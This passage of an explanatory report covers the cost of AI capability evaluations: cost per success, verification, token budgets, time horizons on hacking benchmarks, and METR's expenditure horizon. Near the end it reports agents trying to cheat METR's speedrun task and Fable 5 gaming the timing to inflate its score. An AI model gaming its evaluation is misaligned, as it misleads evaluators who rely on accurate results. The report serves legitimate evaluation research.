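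Attempts also depend on each other when the model retries within the same conversation, because it can see its earlier failures. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that having a failed call in the context made small models more likely to repeat it, even though seeing the failure should help. For C/p to apply, each attempt should start in a new conversation.

### Tasks with no successes

An average success rate can hide the tasks that a model never solves. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) had models attempt 507 business tasks 20 times each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of attempts. If it had that chance on every task, it would succeed 20 times in a row on about one task in 50,000. But its estimated rate of 20 straight successes was 46.9%, so it did nearly half of the tasks almost perfectly and must have done much worse on the rest. Kimi K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once,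 which leaves 31 that it never solved. Dividing its total cost by its total successes would give a reasonable-looking cost per success, but wouldn't show that it might be unable to do those 31 tasks.

When a model never succeeds at a task, C/p has no finite value. Erol and colleagues treat it as infinite, while AIChipBench leaves it undefined. But failing n times doesn't prove that success is impossible. The chance of n failures is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So with 95% confidence, the success rate is below 3/n and the expected cost per success is above nC/3, a third of the money spent so far. The expected cost has no upper limit, because the true success rate could be zero.

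Irregular says evaluators should report how much they spent on an unsolved challenge before giving up. It contrasts a challenge still unsolved after $10,000 of tokens with one abandoned after $2. If the money was spent on many separate attempts, a success probably costs more than about $3,300 in the first case and more than 67 cents in the second. An evaluator would have to spend about $3,000 on failed attempts to show that an attack costs over $1,000 per success.

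Erol and colleagues' experiments used eight tries per question, which leaves the success rate very uncertain. The 3/n rule is rough with so few tries, but an exact calculation shows that a model with a 31% chance of success on each try would still fail all eight about one time in twenty. On an AIME question at o1's average price of 52 cents per try, eight failures therefore rule out only costs below about $1.70 per success. The frontier calculation would nevertheless use the expert's full $20 for that question.

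The bound applies only to the setup the evaluator tested. A better prompt, another scaffold or a higher cap can raise p, however many attempts failed under the old setup. Failures on 100 different tasks also limit only the average success rate, so one of those tasks could still be solvable in a few more attempts.

### The cost of checking

C/p assumes that checking whether an attempt succeeded costs nothing. That is nearly true in Irregular's tests, where the attacker either reaches the goal or doesn't. If every attempt also needs a check that costs V, the expected cost becomes (C + V)/p. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) uses a formula of this kind for mathematics problems and measures the cost of each verifier call in tokens.

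*HYPE-EDIT-1* (Chan and Allen, 2026) includes the cost of human review when comparing image-editing models, and allows each model at most four tries at an edit. It assumes that a reviewer earning $50 an hour spends 20 seconds on each image, which costs 27.8 cents. The cheapest models tested cost 3 cents per image, so reviewing one of their images costs about nine times as much as generating it.

| Model | Price per image | Images passed | Cost per successful edit | Same, without review |
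|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riverflow 2 (beta) | $0.15 | 82.7% | $0.66 | $0.23 |
| Seedream 4.0 | $0.03 | 35.6% | $1.42 | $0.14 |

The last column comes from Chan and Allen's formula with the review cost set to zero. Seedream is cheaper than Riverflow without review but more than twice as expensive with it, because every failure also takes the reviewer's time. Even if Seedream's images were free, a successful edit would cost $1.28 in review time.

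Chan and Allen work for Sourceful, which makes Riverflow, and the 20-second review time is their own assumption. The ranking doesn't depend much on it, because with their pass rates Riverflow is cheaper whenever a review takes more than about two seconds. The ranking does depend on the pass rates, which come from tasks Sourceful created.

Automatic checks can be expensive too. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026), the models that played the customer and judged the results cost $0.59 per trial. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating work is falling fast, while slow feedback and a shortage of experts push up the cost of verifying it. If so, V will make up a growing share of the cost per success, and cheaper tokens will reduce the total by less and less.

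After a failed attempt, many buyers would pay a person to finish the job instead of trying the model again. METR points to GDPval, a benchmark of professional work whose cost measures include expert review and human rework. If a person costs H to redo the job, trying the model once and hiring the person only if it fails costs C + V + (1 − p)H on average. This is cheaper than hiring the person from the start if C + V is less than pH. For a $100 job and a model that succeeds 30% of the time, the attempt and the check must together cost less than $30.

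Leaving out the cost of checking answers can make a useless model look like the best one. Erol and colleagues told a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to answer multiple-choice science questions at random. It cost about $0.0002 per correct answer, while the best model that wasn't told to guess, with an expert as a backup, cost $8.07 per question. A random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so a correct answer takes four guesses on average. But the user doesn't know which guess is right, and paying an expert to find out means paying for the answer itself.

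Taking a majority vote among several answers doesn't require a verifier, but the cost includes every answer. In Erol and colleagues' tests, voting among three or four answers didn't lower the frontier cost on any of the six datasets.

When a verifier accepts some wrong answers, more attempts don't lower the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose a model solves a task 2% of the time and the verifier accepts 2% of its failures. About half of the accepted answers will be wrong. Each success will seem to take about 25 attempts on average but will actually take 50, plus the work of finding the wrong answers. With the same verifier, a model that succeeds 80% of the time would have about one wrong answer in every 200 accepted. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that weaker models had more false positives on two sets of programming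 problems with incomplete tests. Once they counted the harm done by wrong answers, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

An incomplete check can miss large errors even in a field with exact measurements. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) describes a circuit model that appeared to have only a few percent distortion when the calculation included just whole-number harmonics, but about 41% when it included the full spectrum. Anyone using the narrower calculation to work out the cost per solved task could have counted this failure as a success.

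## How much does a measured capability depend on the budget allowed?

A cap on tokens affects the score as well as the cost of each success, because an agent that runs out of budget gets the same zero as one that could never have solved the task. McFadyen and colleagues at AISI measured this effect by running up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with caps of 5 to 100 million tokens per run. They say these caps are ten to a thousand times the usual ones, although on two software benchmarks the largest published budgets were already more than half the size of theirs.

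In the main experiment, six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 (three versions each of Claude Opus and GPT-5) used the same simple scaffold on five benchmarks. TerminalBench has command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro has tasks that involve changing real software projects. FrontierMath has research-style mathematics problems, Humanity's Last Exam has expert questions from many fields, and HealthBench has medical questions graded against doctors' criteria. For two other benchmarks, the team reused data from AISI's hacking tests, in which ten models had tried 71 capture-the-flag challenges and five had tried The Last Ones, the simulated network attack. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, so the shapes of the curves are more useful than the scores.

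Runs this long do not fit into a model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Whenever the conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier turns with the model's own summary of them, a technique called context compaction. The agent could submit up to 999 answers in one run. After each wrong answer, the scaffold prompted it to refine the answer or try a substantially different approach. The run ended if a separate model judged three or more submissions in a row to be equivalent.

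Each model attempted each task ten times. In the five runs without feedback, the scaffold replied only that it had saved the answer. In the other five, it gave feedback on whether the answer was right, and a fully correct answer ended the run. A run's score at t tokens is the best score among the answers submitted by then. The score-expenditure curve is the average of this score over all runs.

### Where the curves flattened

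The table gives the average gain across the six models when the budget rises from the top of the usual range to the experiment's cap. The last column shows that gain divided by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
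| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that results on the software benchmarks would improve little beyond the usual budgets. That seems right for SWE-Bench Pro. TerminalBench gained only 1.3 points, but its budget rose by only about a third. Its gain per tenfold increase in budget was close to FrontierMath's, though this is a rough figure extrapolated from a short piece of the curve. The 7.3 million tokens also correspond to the longest time limit on the TerminalBench leaderboard, 3.3 hours, while the median limit is 15 minutes. In its July 2026 post, AISI started from a lower budget and reported that raising it from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the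 two software benchmarks by about 25%.

The team counted a model as having levelled off if its gain over the last doubling of the budget, converted to a rate per tenfold increase, was below one point. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the cap of 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the capture-the-flag challenges at 50 million. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most of the later ones kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of the six levelled off between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. Every model levelled off on HealthBench within 16,000 tokens. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score and the much newer Claude Mythos Preview at a high one, while the three models released between them were still improving.

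A curve needs to gain only one point per tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points per doubling, to count as still rising. Each model made 430 runs on TerminalBench in each feedback condition, so two successes between 5 and 10 million tokens would be enough to meet that threshold. On FrontierMath, where the team used only 12 problems, one late success would be enough.

### Repeated answers and feedback

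Some curves flattened because runs ended before the agents had used up their budget. With feedback, agents solved SWE-Bench Pro tasks in 68.7% of runs. In another 31.0%, they repeated themselves until the scaffold ended the run. They ran out of tokens in only 0.3%, so a higher cap could hardly have improved the score. A scaffold that kept the agents trying new approaches might have, but the team tested only one scaffold.

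This table shows how much success rates rose between the first submission and the last, with and without feedback.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Runs with feedback that used up their tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 points | 25.2 points | 4.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 0.3% |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 0.5% |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 13.2% |
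| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 5.0% |

Feedback made a statistically significant difference to eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On the exam, agents kept gaining from new answers for 12 or 13 submissions. The team had removed the multiple-choice questions, which an agent could have solved by trying each option.

An agent that learns whether each answer is right has a verifier, which real users may not have. Someone breaking into a computer can usually tell whether it worked, and a programmer can run tests. But a person who asks a hard question about ancient languages because they don't know the answer can't tell the model that its first four attempts were wrong, so they wouldn't get the 25-point gain.

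The runs without feedback also depend on a verifier, because a run gets credit if any of its submissions was right, even if the agent later replaced it. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or only the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models replaced good answers with worse ones. Success rates did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because agents that found a correct fix kept it. In a small pilot, using a language model to pick the best submission recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

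A capability score depends on the whole test setup. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) expresses the success rate as a function of the model and the protocol, given the tasks, the information the model can see, its environment, its scaffold and its budget. Many publications leave out some of these details. Of 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked for these benchmarks, 42 gave no token limit and 57 gave no cost limit.

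### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also reanalysed their runs to compare one long attempt with ten short ones. For a total budget of B tokens, they cut off ten runs at B/10 tokens each and counted a task as solved if any of them had found a right answer by then.

| Benchmark | Solved by one run at the full cap | Solved by at least one of ten runs at a tenth of the cap | Total budget at which ten runs overtake one |
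|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

On benchmarks where a model only has to write an answer, splitting the token budget across ten short runs works much better than using it all on one long run. Where an agent works with tools and has to build on earlier steps, splitting helps only once each of the ten runs has hundreds of thousands of tokens or more. The benefit was also smaller for newer models. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

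The comparison matches the agents' token limits, not the number of tokens they used. On Humanity's Last Exam, few runs used up their 5 million tokens, so ten runs with 500,000 tokens each may have used far more in total than the single run. The table therefore doesn't show that ten short runs are better value for money at the cap.

Another weakness of the HealthBench result is that some of the 28-point gain is probably grading error. An answer counts as a success if a grading model gives it more than 0.38 out of 1. When the team checked this grader against two stronger models, it had scored 17% of answers too high by more than 0.2 and about as many too low. Taking the best of ten answers favours the ones the grader overrated, so these errors don't cancel out as they would in an average, although the team argues that they do. If errors were independent, there would be an 84% chance that at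 least one of ten answers was overrated by this much. Errors cluster on particular questions, so the actual chance is lower. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same grader wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers, far too few to explain the gain there.

Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, explain why several short runs can't always replace a long one. Successful runs on a given task tend to need about the same number of tokens, so runs cut off well below that number nearly always fail, however many there are. Long and short runs would be interchangeable only if every token had the same chance of leading to success, no matter how much work came before it.

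### Time horizons at different budgets

A percentage of tasks solved is hard to relate to real work, so AISI and METR also report time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, measured by how long a human expert would need. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble the tasks in AISI's test suite.

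To calculate a horizon, AISI needs a human time for every task. It timed experts on over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then fits a logistic curve to the model's results, which in its usual form is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log h

where p is the chance of success, h is the human time, and the fit determines α and β. The 80% horizon is the value of h at which p is 0.8. To see how the horizon depends on budget, AISI counts a run as a success at 2.5 million tokens only if the agent finished within that number, and then repeats the fit for larger budgets.

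In the July results, one recent model's 80% horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. For the most capable models, the estimate rose from roughly two hours to 14. Lyptus Research found a similar effect at a 50% success rate. GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon on hacking tasks rose from 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours with 10 million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In all three cases, each doubling of the budget lengthened the horizon by about 50% to 70%.

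The 14-hour figure is the least certain of these. It is an extrapolation, because the longest task in AISI's suite takes 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. In May, AISI wrote that without the 2.5-million cap, success rates were so high that it couldn't calculate horizons. The July fit includes a penalty, a standard technique that keeps estimates finite when a model solves almost every task, but the result depends partly on that penalty.

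The budget also changes how fast the models seem to be improving. For models released in the year before July, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The Decoder's article on AISI's July results gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller. Over a year, a horizon that doubles every 80 days grows about 24-fold, while one that doubles every 50 days grows about 160-fold.

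But the choice of models matters at least as much. In February, AISI had estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, or about 143 days, also with 2.5 million tokens. That estimate went back to late 2024 and did not include Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, which both did much better than the trend predicted. AISI keeps the small budget so it can compare new models with old ones, and acknowledges that this understates what current models can do.

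### Why a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks

AISI compared the human time for each task with the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve it. The data cover 78 of its own hacking challenges and 211 of METR's software tasks. The relationship is a power law,

tokens needed = a × (human time)^b

with an exponent b of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If b is 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens. If b is 0.7, it needs about 1.6 times as many. Suppose that a one-hour task needs 1 million tokens (an invented figure).

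| Human time | Tokens needed if b = 0.7 | Tokens needed if b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.4 million | 0.25 million |
| 1 hour | 1 million | 1 million |
| 8 hours | 4.3 million | 8 million |
| 40 hours | 13 million | 40 million |

With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, an agent can finish the first two tasks but not the others, however capable it is. An evaluator who looked only at the scores would conclude that the model can't do a full day's work. The relationship between task length and token use holds even for the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, so AISI argues that long tasks use so many tokens mainly because the work requires them, not because agents are wasteful.

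The exact numbers are less clear. AISI writes that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. With an exponent of 1, an hour-long task would take 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, so 5,000 tokens would become 300,000, not millions. The examples would fit better if the exponent described human time as a power of tokens, rather than tokens as a power of human time. AISI had not published the full analysis when it gave these figures.

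Some long tasks also need far fewer tokens than the trend suggests. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest hacking tasks in every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them in every attempt. These results are hard to reconcile with a two-hour horizon for the best models at that budget, unless those models often fail at shorter tasks or the July estimate leaves some of those models out.

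The time a task takes a human predicts token use less well when the tasks are similar in length. When Bai and colleagues ran agents on bug-fixing tasks, the rank correlation between experts' time estimates and token use was only 0.32. Most of those bugs fall within about a tenfold range of length, while AISI's tasks range from minutes to many hours. Bai and colleagues also measured what agents typically spent, including on failed runs, rather than the least that any agent needed.

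Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the measured horizon about sevenfold. Under AISI's power law, the increase would have been at least 20-fold if tokens were the only obstacle. The suite has too few long tasks to show a 20-fold increase, but agents also fail at long tasks for other reasons, such as making an early mistake that they never notice.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that an agent that spends ten times as much on a task ten times as long is doing more work at the same fraction of what a person would cost. If the agent instead had to spend ten times as much on the same task, its cost would approach a person's, and this kind of improvement could happen only once before the agent became too expensive to be worth using.

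In AISI's figures, the token allowance rises faster than the time horizon. An allowance of 2.5 million tokens for a two-hour horizon is 1.25 million per hour of expert work, while 50 million for 14 hours is about 3.6 million per hour. The agents still cost far less than people would. In AISI's March tests, the most expensive run with a 50-million-token cap cost less than $60, while an expert paid $50 an hour would cost $700 for 14 hours.

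### What newer models do with a larger budget

McFadyen and colleagues split the progress between models into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how many output tokens it needs to solve them. Reach improved on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. Between the oldest model and the newest, the chance of being within reach rose by about 49 percentage points for a capture-the-flag challenge of average difficulty, but by under four points for SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench.

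Efficiency improved on four of the six benchmarks. On the capture-the-flag challenges, the newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens per solved challenge as the oldest. Part of that drop may come from comparing different sets of challenges, since each model's figure covers only the challenges it solved. On the 27 challenges that every model solved, the newest needed about 40% as many tokens as the oldest. On SWE-Bench Pro, token use fell by about a fifth, and on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam there was no clear change. So newer models improved mostly by solving tasks that older ones couldn't, and the tokens needed for tasks that older models could already solve fell much less consistently.

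Researchers disagree about whether newer models also gain more from each additional token. AISI's July post reports that they do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds no consistent trend in the gain per token, although the largest useful budget grows over time. McFadyen and colleagues' data could reconcile these findings. Once models had begun to solve tasks, newer ones gained more than older ones per tenfold increase in tokens on the capture-the-flag challenges, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but there was little or no such trend on the other three benchmarks.

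Averages also hide some regressions. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. The newest model with the largest budget is therefore not always the best choice for a given task.

### How large a budget is enough?

AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by raising the budget until further increases no longer extend what the model can do. If a model fails a task on a smaller budget, the evaluator can't tell whether it lacked the ability or needed more tokens. A failure above the minimum is more likely to be due to the model, or at least the model with that scaffold.

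*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) defines the minimum sufficient budget as the smallest number of thinking tokens at which a model reaches at least 95% of its accuracy without a cap, and continues to do so at every larger budget. On two sets of fairly routine mathematics problems, the tested model needed only 256 tokens, the smallest budget in the experiment. On AIME questions, no such budget existed because accuracy never settled.

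The 95% rule would be risky for dangerous capabilities because it lets an evaluator miss one success in twenty, and the missed successes are likely to be on the longest and hardest tasks. AISI's focus on reach avoids this problem. With either approach, evaluators can't know where a curve flattens without paying for runs beyond that point. If the largest useful budget grows with each generation of models, they will have to pay for such runs again each time.

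One way to save money is to run fewer repetitions. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool, optstop, that ends an evaluation once the estimate of a model's performance is precise enough or has stopped changing. In tests on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the scores. Those tests covered questions and writing tasks but no long agent runs, and the tool does not shorten individual runs. To avoid missing rare successes, it requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%. By the 3/n rule, ruling out a 1% success rate with 95% confidence takes about 300 attempts without a success.

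Measuring a whole curve precisely takes many more runs than measuring one point on it. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, studied curves that show accuracy against the number of answers a model generates before a verifier picks the best. The margin of error has to hold for all points at once, to guard against choosing a budget whose score is high by chance. For a benchmark of 100 questions and 64 possible budgets, a standard method needs 192,000 answers to get every point within about three percentage points with 95% confidence. That many runs would cost $1.9 million at the average cost of AISI's long hacking runs, which is $10 or so each. Much of that expense is avoidable, because most of the variation comes from differences between questions, and an evaluator who reuses the same questions doesn't need extra runs to average it out.

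### Predicting expensive runs from cheap ones

If evaluators could predict the results of long runs from short ones, they could avoid most of the cost. The simplest method is to extend the curve of success rate against token budget. In AISI's March tests, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's illustration, a model solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of 5.4 points per doubling. If that pattern continued, reaching 60% would take about 2.4 billion tokens per attempt.

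The pattern may not continue, and the curves for single tasks suggest why. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) limited how much a model could write on a problem and found an S-shaped curve. Accuracy was near zero when the limit was below the length a solution needs, rose steeply around that length, and then levelled off. It writes this as

accuracy at limit g = p_max × φ(g)

where p_max is the accuracy with unlimited room and φ(g), which rises from 0 to 1, is roughly the chance that a solution fits into g tokens.

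A benchmark's curve is the average of many such curves. Suppose a model can solve 80 tasks, of which 20 need between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, 20 need between 100,000 and 1 million, and so on up to 100 million. Each tenfold increase in budget then adds 20 solved tasks, so the total rises in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the budget. The line stops rising at 100 million tokens, because the model has solved every task it can. An evaluator who stopped at 1 million tokens would see the same straight line whether the model could solve 80 tasks or 800.

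Jorgensen and colleagues therefore model each task separately instead of extending the average. They report that 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens each are enough to tell successive generations of models apart. The full evaluation uses five runs on each of 107 tasks with up to 50 million tokens per run, so its total token limit is more than a thousand times as large. Short runs can therefore help evaluators decide whether a new model is better than the last one and worth testing with the full evaluation.

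Low-budget runs are much less useful for predicting which new tasks a model will solve, and Jorgensen and colleagues found such tasks hard to predict from older models as well. They conclude that evaluators will have to keep increasing the length of their runs. The change between models can be abrupt. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had no successes to fit a curve to, so curve fitting could not have predicted this change.

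## What does elicitation cost beyond running the model?

The expected cost per success, C/p, covers attempts in a setup that already exists. Before the first attempt, someone may have to build a scaffold, pay experts to write prompts and tests, or train the model further. If this one-off cost is F and the running cost of each success is c, the average cost over N successes is

F/N + c

Suppose an engineer who earns $150 an hour spends 200 hours building a scaffold, so F is $30,000. With the scaffold, each success costs $50. The engineer then publishes it, and a latecomer needs only 16 hours to install and adapt it, so the latecomer's F is $2,400. (All these numbers are invented.)

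| Successes | Average cost for the builder | Average cost for the latecomer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30,050 | $2,450 |
| 10 | $3,050 | $290 |
| 100 | $350 | $74 |
| 1,000 | $80 | $52 |
| 10,000 | $53 | $50 |

Publishing the scaffold cuts the cost of a single success by 92%, but hardly matters to someone who needs 10,000 successes. Lower token prices mainly help someone who needs many successes. If c consists entirely of tokens and their price halves, the latecomer's first success still costs $2,425, while the average cost over 10,000 successes falls by almost half.

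F also determines for whom the scaffold is worth building or installing. If a success costs $500 without the scaffold, the builder needs at least 67 successes to recover the $30,000, but the latecomer needs only six. Publishing the scaffold can therefore make an attack worthwhile for someone with few targets, even if the model, its success rate and its token price stay the same.

Cost-per-success figures usually leave F out. Irregular's measure, for example, counts the money spent on runs but not the work of building the scaffold. Safeguards also add to a misuser's cost, either once or on every attempt.

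### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed a measure that combines spending on labour, tokens and experiments into one budget. An agent's "expenditure horizon" on a problem is the budget at which the agent and a human make equal progress. The agent makes more progress than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The measure is based on the assumption that agents make quick gains and then level off, while people keep finding improvements at a steadier rate.

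METR tested it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight graphics processors (GPUs). Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

To estimate what human progress costs, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors about six of their records. Those records took 142 hours of work and made training 9.8% faster in total, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the labour behind each record from the code and the discussion around it. Those estimates were too low for the six records with known hours, so METR multiplied them all by 1.58, which gives about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500. Because METR had only six records to calibrate against, the correction factor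 could be anywhere from 1.07 to 2.62, and that uncertainty alone puts the cost between roughly $1,600 and $3,900.

The contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed, which a latecomer can skip. By Opus's uncorrected estimates, a 1% gain took about two hours when a contributor imported a known technique and roughly eight times as long when the contributor invented one. Copying a finished record would take even less work than adapting a technique from elsewhere, so F could drop more than eightfold after publication.

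METR then gave six models the record from March 2026, which had a training time of 85.56 seconds, and let each work alone for up to five days on a budget of $10,000. Each agent had 32 GPUs for its experiments. The apparent progress by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 was only noise in the timings, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons from $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest. After spending $3,300 each, the agent and a human would both have made training about 1.3% faster, saving just over a second.

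Those horizons are small next to the roughly $250,000 that METR estimates for all the human labour in the contest. Running an agent again would not necessarily help. METR argues that if agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, a second run will find few that the first one missed.

The horizon also differs from the amount an agent saves, because at the horizon the agent and the human cost the same and the saving is zero. Suppose a human would charge $2,500 for a 1% gain, and an agent finds that gain for $500 but needs another $2,750 to reach 1.3%. The agent's horizon is $3,250, but the cheapest plan is to stop it at $500 and hire a human for the rest, which saves $2,000. METR calls the largest possible saving the "cost saving" and considers it closer to an agent's economic value than the horizon is, but harder to estimate.

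Both measures depend heavily on the assumed price of human progress, as METR's own figures show:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Raising the assumed cost tenfold lengthens Opus's horizon 120-fold. METR says the models stay in roughly the same order, but these two swap places at the lowest assumed cost. The $14,400 figure exceeds the budget METR describes for a run, so it probably relies on the assumption that Opus's curve would have stayed flat.

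### When tokens are the smaller part of the bill

In most of METR's runs, experiments made up around 70% to 90% of the cost. A $10,000 run would therefore include $1,000 to $3,000 of tokens, and halving the token price would reduce the total by 5% to 15%. Counting only tokens would understate the cost of this capability by a factor of three to ten.

The human contributors spent much less on experiments. The two METR interviewed each paid $3,000 to $4,000 for GPU time across 25 records in total, or about $300 per record. The six records they discussed took an average of 24 hours of work each, which would cost about $3,550 at the wage METR uses. One contributor said ideas were the bottleneck. METR therefore leaves GPU time out of its estimate of the human cost. The agents' budgets include it, so the comparison slightly favours the humans.

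The agents' share was so high partly because METR kept 32 GPUs available at all times, and agents ran many experiments that a more careful setup would have avoided. Cheaper experiments would not lengthen the horizons much, though. If an agent's progress stops at 1.5%, a human can match it for $3,750, so the horizon can't exceed $3,750 even if the agent's experiments are free.

METR's curves also leave out some of the human work. Its staff revised the task several times after seeing agents try to cheat, and re-ran each claimed improvement at least 40 times. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the ideas from the two best models good enough to adopt. Those ideas accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's.

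Better models may need more of this checking. METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, as The Decoder points out in its article on the measure. The research group Fulcrum tested Fable 5 on a similar contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible on one GPU. With 100 million tokens per run, Fable beat the record by 7.6%, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 failed to beat it. The test software had recorded a gain of 22% for Fable before people found and removed the changes that only gamed the timing. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Fulcrum argues that such tasks take more human effort to set up as they get more complex. If so, F could rise for harder work even as tokens get cheaper.

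METR names several limits to its measure. The measure suits problems where progress comes in small, regular steps, because occasional breakthroughs make both curves hard to estimate. Earlier work by agents shortens the horizon by using up the easy gains, and at least one of the records before METR's starting point was AI-generated. A developer may also have trained its model on the same problem, which would distort the result. If agents stop levelling off sooner than humans, the curves no longer cross and the horizon is undefined.

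The measure also covers only agents that work alone. In November, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) described a pilot in which people worked with a model for up to eight hours to speed up a training script. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. At $150 an hour, the newer model would save about $540 of labour on this task. An evaluator who counted only the cost of tokens would miss that saving.

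For a dangerous capability, an expenditure horizon could show whether a group that can already hire experts would save money by using an agent instead. It is less informative about people no expert will work for at any price, since even an agent with a horizon of zero could give them something they could not otherwise get. Many attacks also either succeed or fail, so there is no steady series of 1% gains to price, and there is no public record of what criminals' labour costs.

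### Eliciting a capability or teaching it

When F includes further training, the cost depends on what the model already knows. A model may do badly on a task because it lacks the ability, or because it has the ability but doesn't use it when asked. One model of each kind can match each other's scores both before and after training, although the first had to learn a skill and the second only had to learn which skill to apply.

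Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to tell these cases apart by counting the information that training adds. Before the model trains on each example, they record the probability it gives to the right answer. If that probability is p, the loss on the example is −log₂ p bits. A probability of 1/2 is a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 1/16 is a loss of 4 bits. Excess description length (EDL) is the sum of these losses over all n training examples, minus what the fully trained model would lose on n new examples:

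EDL = (loss₁ + loss₂ + … + lossₙ) − n × (final average loss on new examples)

In a hypothetical case, two models each train on 1,000 examples. Both start with a loss of 4 bits and finish with an average loss of 1 bit on new examples.

| | Ability already present | Ability absent |
|---|---|---|
| Losses during training | 4 bits, then 2, then 1 on every later example | Fall steadily from 4 bits to 1 |
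| Sum of losses | 1,004 bits | about 2,500 bits |
| Final loss × 1,000 | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
| EDL | 4 bits | about 1,500 bits |

The first model needed two examples to work out what the task was. The second kept improving over all 1,000.

A small EDL suggests a hidden ability only if performance also improved a lot, because EDL is also near zero when a model learns nothing. For example, if the answers in the training data are random, the losses stay the same throughout and the two terms cancel.

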